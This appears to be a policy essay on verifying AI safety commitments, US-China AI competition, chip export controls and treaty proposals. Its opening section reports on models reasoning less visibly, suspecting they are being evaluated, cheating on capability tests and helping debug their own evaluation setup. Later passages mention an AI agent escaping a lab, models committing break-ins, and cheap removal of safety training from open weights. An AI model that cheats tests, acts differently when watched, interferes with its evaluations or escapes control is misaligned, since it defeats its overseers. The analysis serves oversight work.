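Even an independent inspector with full access has to rely on tests and monitoring, and both are getting less reliable. One AI system is now commonly used to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Britain's AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that such a monitor can catch it misbehaving. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected.

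Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In the institute's trials, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If an auditor found the same rate in the 300 tasks described earlier, and trusted only the tasks in which the model suspected nothing, only 12 would remain. Twelve clean results would rule out only an escape rate above about 22%. That calculation is too pessimistic, because a model may behave just as well when it suspects nothing, but the auditor can't assume that it does.

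Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of ability, so a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. Developers also increasingly use models to build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI each used a model to help debug the infrastructure used to evaluate that same model, which would give a misaligned model a chance to interfere.

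The institute had predicted much of this in May. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded from 25 expert interviews that the foundations of today's oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. They recommend that developers track and report changes in how easy their models are to oversee. An auditor could fairly easily check whether developers do this, but none of the accord's deadlines covers it.

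### Which limits on pace an inspector could check

A deal to slow development would also need checking, and some versions would be far easier to check than others. Anyone can see when a company releases a model. Large training runs are also hard to hide from an inspector. Reaching the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips 29 days if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run that size leaves electricity bills and records of which jobs the chips were doing. If the lab rents its chips, the cloud company also has records, which an auditor can compare with the lab's own.

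Computing use is only a rough measure of progress, because training methods keep improving. The chips used for training also serve customers, so an inspector needs job records as well as power bills to tell the two uses apart.

A company's use of its own models for research is the hardest thing to verify. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model covers only research meant to make later models more capable. An evaluator with access to the logs could see that an employee asked the model to fix some code, but the same code might serve both a safety project and a project to build the next model. A stricter rule that let only a named testing team use the model for those 14 days would be easier to enforce, because any other login would be a breach. The company would lose two weeks of safety work with the model, which may be why Anthropic chose the looser version.

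Measuring how much AI speeds up research is harder still. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate of just under two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In November, METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain how to combine it. If a law had barred labs from letting AI more than double the speed of their research, even these researchers, who had the best access to the evidence, could not have determined whether Anthropic was breaking it. It would have been easier for them to check a rule requiring the company to wait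 14 days before giving its researchers a new model.

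## China and the limits of a domestic deal

Chinese labs took no part in the September accord, and an American law would have little power over a lab that trains its models in China. Opponents of safety rules therefore often argue that restraint in the United States would give China the lead in AI.

The strongest version of the objection grants that the dangers are real. The leader in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage. American rules would slow American labs, and Chinese labs are close enough behind to pass them. Beijing would have little reason to slow down in return, and Washington couldn't tell whether it had. There is also little sign that Chinese labs are more careful, since none of the three that signed the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework. The world would then face the same dangers from models it knows less about, built under an authoritarian government.

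Someone could accept nearly all of this and still support safety rules, provided the rules delay American AI development by less than America's lead over China.

### How big the American lead is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to early 2026, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the gap was still a matter of months. Epoch's estimate covers only released models. American labs have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese labs may too.

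The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that Horinger, in Inner Mongolia and one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is 18% of Colossus 2's estimated 946 megawatts, so Horinger gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does.

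Google already had a site of about Horinger's size in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, Horinger will then have about 3% of the computing power of the largest site.

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia produces about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and would still produce about 100 times as much in 2028.

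All these numbers are rough. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's size from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company statements and the supply of chips. One site also can't show how much computing power the whole country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

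Chinese companies also rent American chips in Southeast Asia, and smugglers bring others into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000 chips, which together could have more computing power than Horinger.

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite this shortage, partly because it takes fewer resources to follow other labs than to lead. They can read published research, study rivals' models, and train their own models on those models' answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude.

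This weakens the objection, because a follower that relies on copying has less to copy when the leader slows down. It would catch up, but to get ahead it would need its own discoveries and the computing power to use them.

The computing gap is less reassuring about safety, because a Chinese lab doesn't have to lead the world to build a model that is dangerously good at hacking. If each H100-equivalent did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Horinger could train a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold in about 36 days.

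### How much of the lead safety rules would use

A 30-day test before release uses little of a seven-month lead, and the lab can work on its next model in the meantime. Audits and incident reports take staff time and money, but they need not delay a model. The objection is therefore weak against most of the measures in the accord and the main bills.

The objection that China would catch up is stronger against limits on pace, because the lost time adds up. If Amodei's proposed wait stretched each generation of models from nine months to a year, a lab would produce three generations in three years instead of four, and end up nine months behind where it would have been. If Chinese labs kept up their speed without copying anything, a seven-month lead would be gone. That is close to the worst case, but it suggests that America could maintain such a rule on its own for a year or two without losing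 its lead, though not indefinitely.

### Four answers to the objection

Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead in AI and then give up some of it for safety. In his November essay, he argues that the country should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that his June essay went further, proposing that democracies share supply chains with one another and deny adversaries access. The policy is convenient for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs. It also depends on Beijing cooperating with a country that is trying to keep it behind. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while competing in almost every other area, but each gave up something the other wanted eliminated.

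Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued for years that the controls backfire. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. On this view, the controls give Huawei a protected market, and America would do better if the whole world built its AI on American chips. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators also expect further controls to push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

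They are probably right about the incentive, but the memory shortage suggests that self-sufficiency is years away. Selling chips in the meantime would make a large difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million would be equivalent to 37 Horingers.

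The White House wants to keep the US lead in AI and also talk to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing that lead.

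Others want a treaty first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks nobody yet knows how to control an AI far more capable than people. If that is true, it matters little which country builds one first, because no country would control it. People who fear losing the race and people who want to stop it disagree mainly about whether the winner could control such an AI, and better estimates of China's computing power won't settle that.

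### Chip lobbying and the defence bill

American law bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia may sell the older H200 there with a licence, although Bessent reported few orders. Many members of Congress want tighter limits, and Senate Democrats pressed Trump over export controls during Xi Jinping's visit in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

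Supporters hope to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a safety deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and let Congress review export licences | Protects the lead, but stops the president from offering these chips in a bargain |
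| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department track AI chips | Builds part of what an agreement on counting chips would need |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers | Slows China's own chip production, and gives Beijing another grievance |

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress may well limit chip sales before it limits the models that American labs train with those chips. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains when senators moved to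 add them to the defense bill in July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

Chip lobbying affects a safety deal in two ways. If Nvidia wins the right to sell more chips to China, the American lead shrinks and every lab has a better excuse not to slow down. Nvidia also opposes building tracking or shut-off features into its chips because hackers could exploit them. That is a fair technical concern, but without some way to locate chips, neither government could easily check the other's compliance. Anthropic, by contrast, lobbies for tighter export controls. Both companies could sign the September accord because its four layers of controls don't cover chip sales.

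Nvidia's position weakened on 12 November, when it announced that Huang had resigned. He resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security.

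Four days later the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips abroad. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify the end users, and sellers need extra licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule is meant to enforce export controls, but a list of who is renting large numbers of chips would also help anyone checking compliance with a limit on training.

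Chip policy and diplomacy interfere with each other. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Washington could also offer to relax export controls in return for limits it could verify. An 18-month ban written into law would rule out that offer for the best chips, unless Congress changed the law.

### The incident channel

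Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May. The two countries had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced a more specific result. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI", the administration's term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses nearly the same wording with "AI" in place of "SI" and lists the channel seventh. The two texts differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the Chinese text puts "in November"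 and the American one "by November". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

Bessent said in a November speech that the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

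Even a basic channel between Washington and Beijing could be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A scholar at Tsinghua University, quoted by aisafetychina, warns of this kind of mistake. But a hotline helps only if both sides are willing to use it. China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

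Washington also can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard of. Anthropic took months to find the break-ins its own models had committed. The international channel would be much more useful if American labs promptly reported incidents to their own government, as the Super Intelligence Force is demanding.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in 2024, about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement came three days after the Commerce Department's chip rule, so the two governments can evidently reach narrow agreements while they fight over chips. However, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the truce.

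### Signals from Beijing

In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's economic planning agency had said on 3 November the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle.

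The most striking statement was an essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that runaway self-improvement might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought no Chinese outlet with that much authority had used stronger language about the danger.

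The essay is decent evidence that Chinese officials may now discuss these risks openly, but weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits. China gives up nothing by talking about risks, and a country that is behind gains if the leading country becomes alarmed and slows down. The planned law should be more informative. If China required its own labs to test models before release and report incidents, it would be giving something up for safety whatever America did, and the claim that Beijing would never slow down would be harder to defend.

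### How two states could check each other

An agreement between governments needs stronger checks than a contract with an auditor, because each side would expect the other to cheat. Most proposals for these checks begin with chips, since they are physical objects, only a few companies can make advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them.

Governments could register each chip at the factory and require its owner to report where it goes. Inspectors would compare these records with chipmakers' output and memory supplies. Chips that companies have already sold or smuggled are harder to count. The United States and China would also both have to trust any tracking device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. Beijing is unlikely to accept a tracker designed in America unless its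 own engineers can take it apart.

Large data centres are easier to find, as Epoch AI showed by estimating Horinger's size partly from satellite images. But such images can't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would have to go inside. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If an operator secretly used 2,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examined the records of 150 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 2,000 (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

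Records can be forged, and Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to detect forgeries. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would declare how it had trained the model. Inspectors would then repeat a small part of the training and check whether it produced the saved snapshot. The method needs chips that can store snapshots securely and a place to repeat the training where neither side could steal the model.

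None of this works on chips that inspectors don't know about, and how much that matters depends on how many operations the limit allows. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 2,000 hidden chips would need four years to reach the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit therefore needs much more intrusive inspection than a higher one.

### A treaty to halt the largest training runs

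*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a strict limit on AI training. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need oversight. People could keep using existing models.

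To make this enforceable, the draft would move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. The threshold has some basis, since 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach the limit. Because better training methods would let a cheater do more with the same chips, the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

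The research ban is the hardest part to defend. Governments can count data centres, but a new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics. Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring what scientists work on. Many people in a democracy would reject that, and few outsiders could check whether China was doing it. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme to develop them after signing it.

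Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The Tsinghua scholar calls even a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow work on shared risks, such as comparing safety tests and running joint incident drills.

The narrow measures would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, as MIRI could point out, but they could come before a broader agreement. After a year of exchanging test methods and warnings, governments would know more about whether the other side tells the truth. Arms control agreements have often built on earlier, smaller ones.

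### Models that anyone can download

Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that use of efficient open-weight models is growing, and that Chinese chips already run some popular ones and are beginning to train others.

The accord's controls are close to useless against a model whose weights are already public. Its developer can't monitor what users do with it, and users can strip out the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The US government could order American websites to stop hosting a dangerous Chinese model, but copies would remain elsewhere.

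Open weights also do a lot of good. Independent researchers can study the models, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to a technology company, and customers have an alternative to a few large labs. Most open models aren't dangerous enough to justify giving up these benefits. A reasonable rule would require only the most capable ones to be tested before release. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would cover some American open models, but a testing requirement for Chinese developers would have to come from Chinese law or an agreement between the two governments.

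Beijing may have its own reasons to agree. A downloadable model that can break into American banks can probably break into Chinese ones, and a criminal in either country could use it.

Until such an agreement exists, holding back an American model mostly gives defenders more time to prepare. If Anthropic restricts a model that can find serious software flaws, and an open model can do the same seven months later, software companies have seven months to fix the flaws the first model finds. Small utilities and hospitals often take longer than that to install updates, so the help the June order promises them would be useful against attackers using any model, including a Chinese one.
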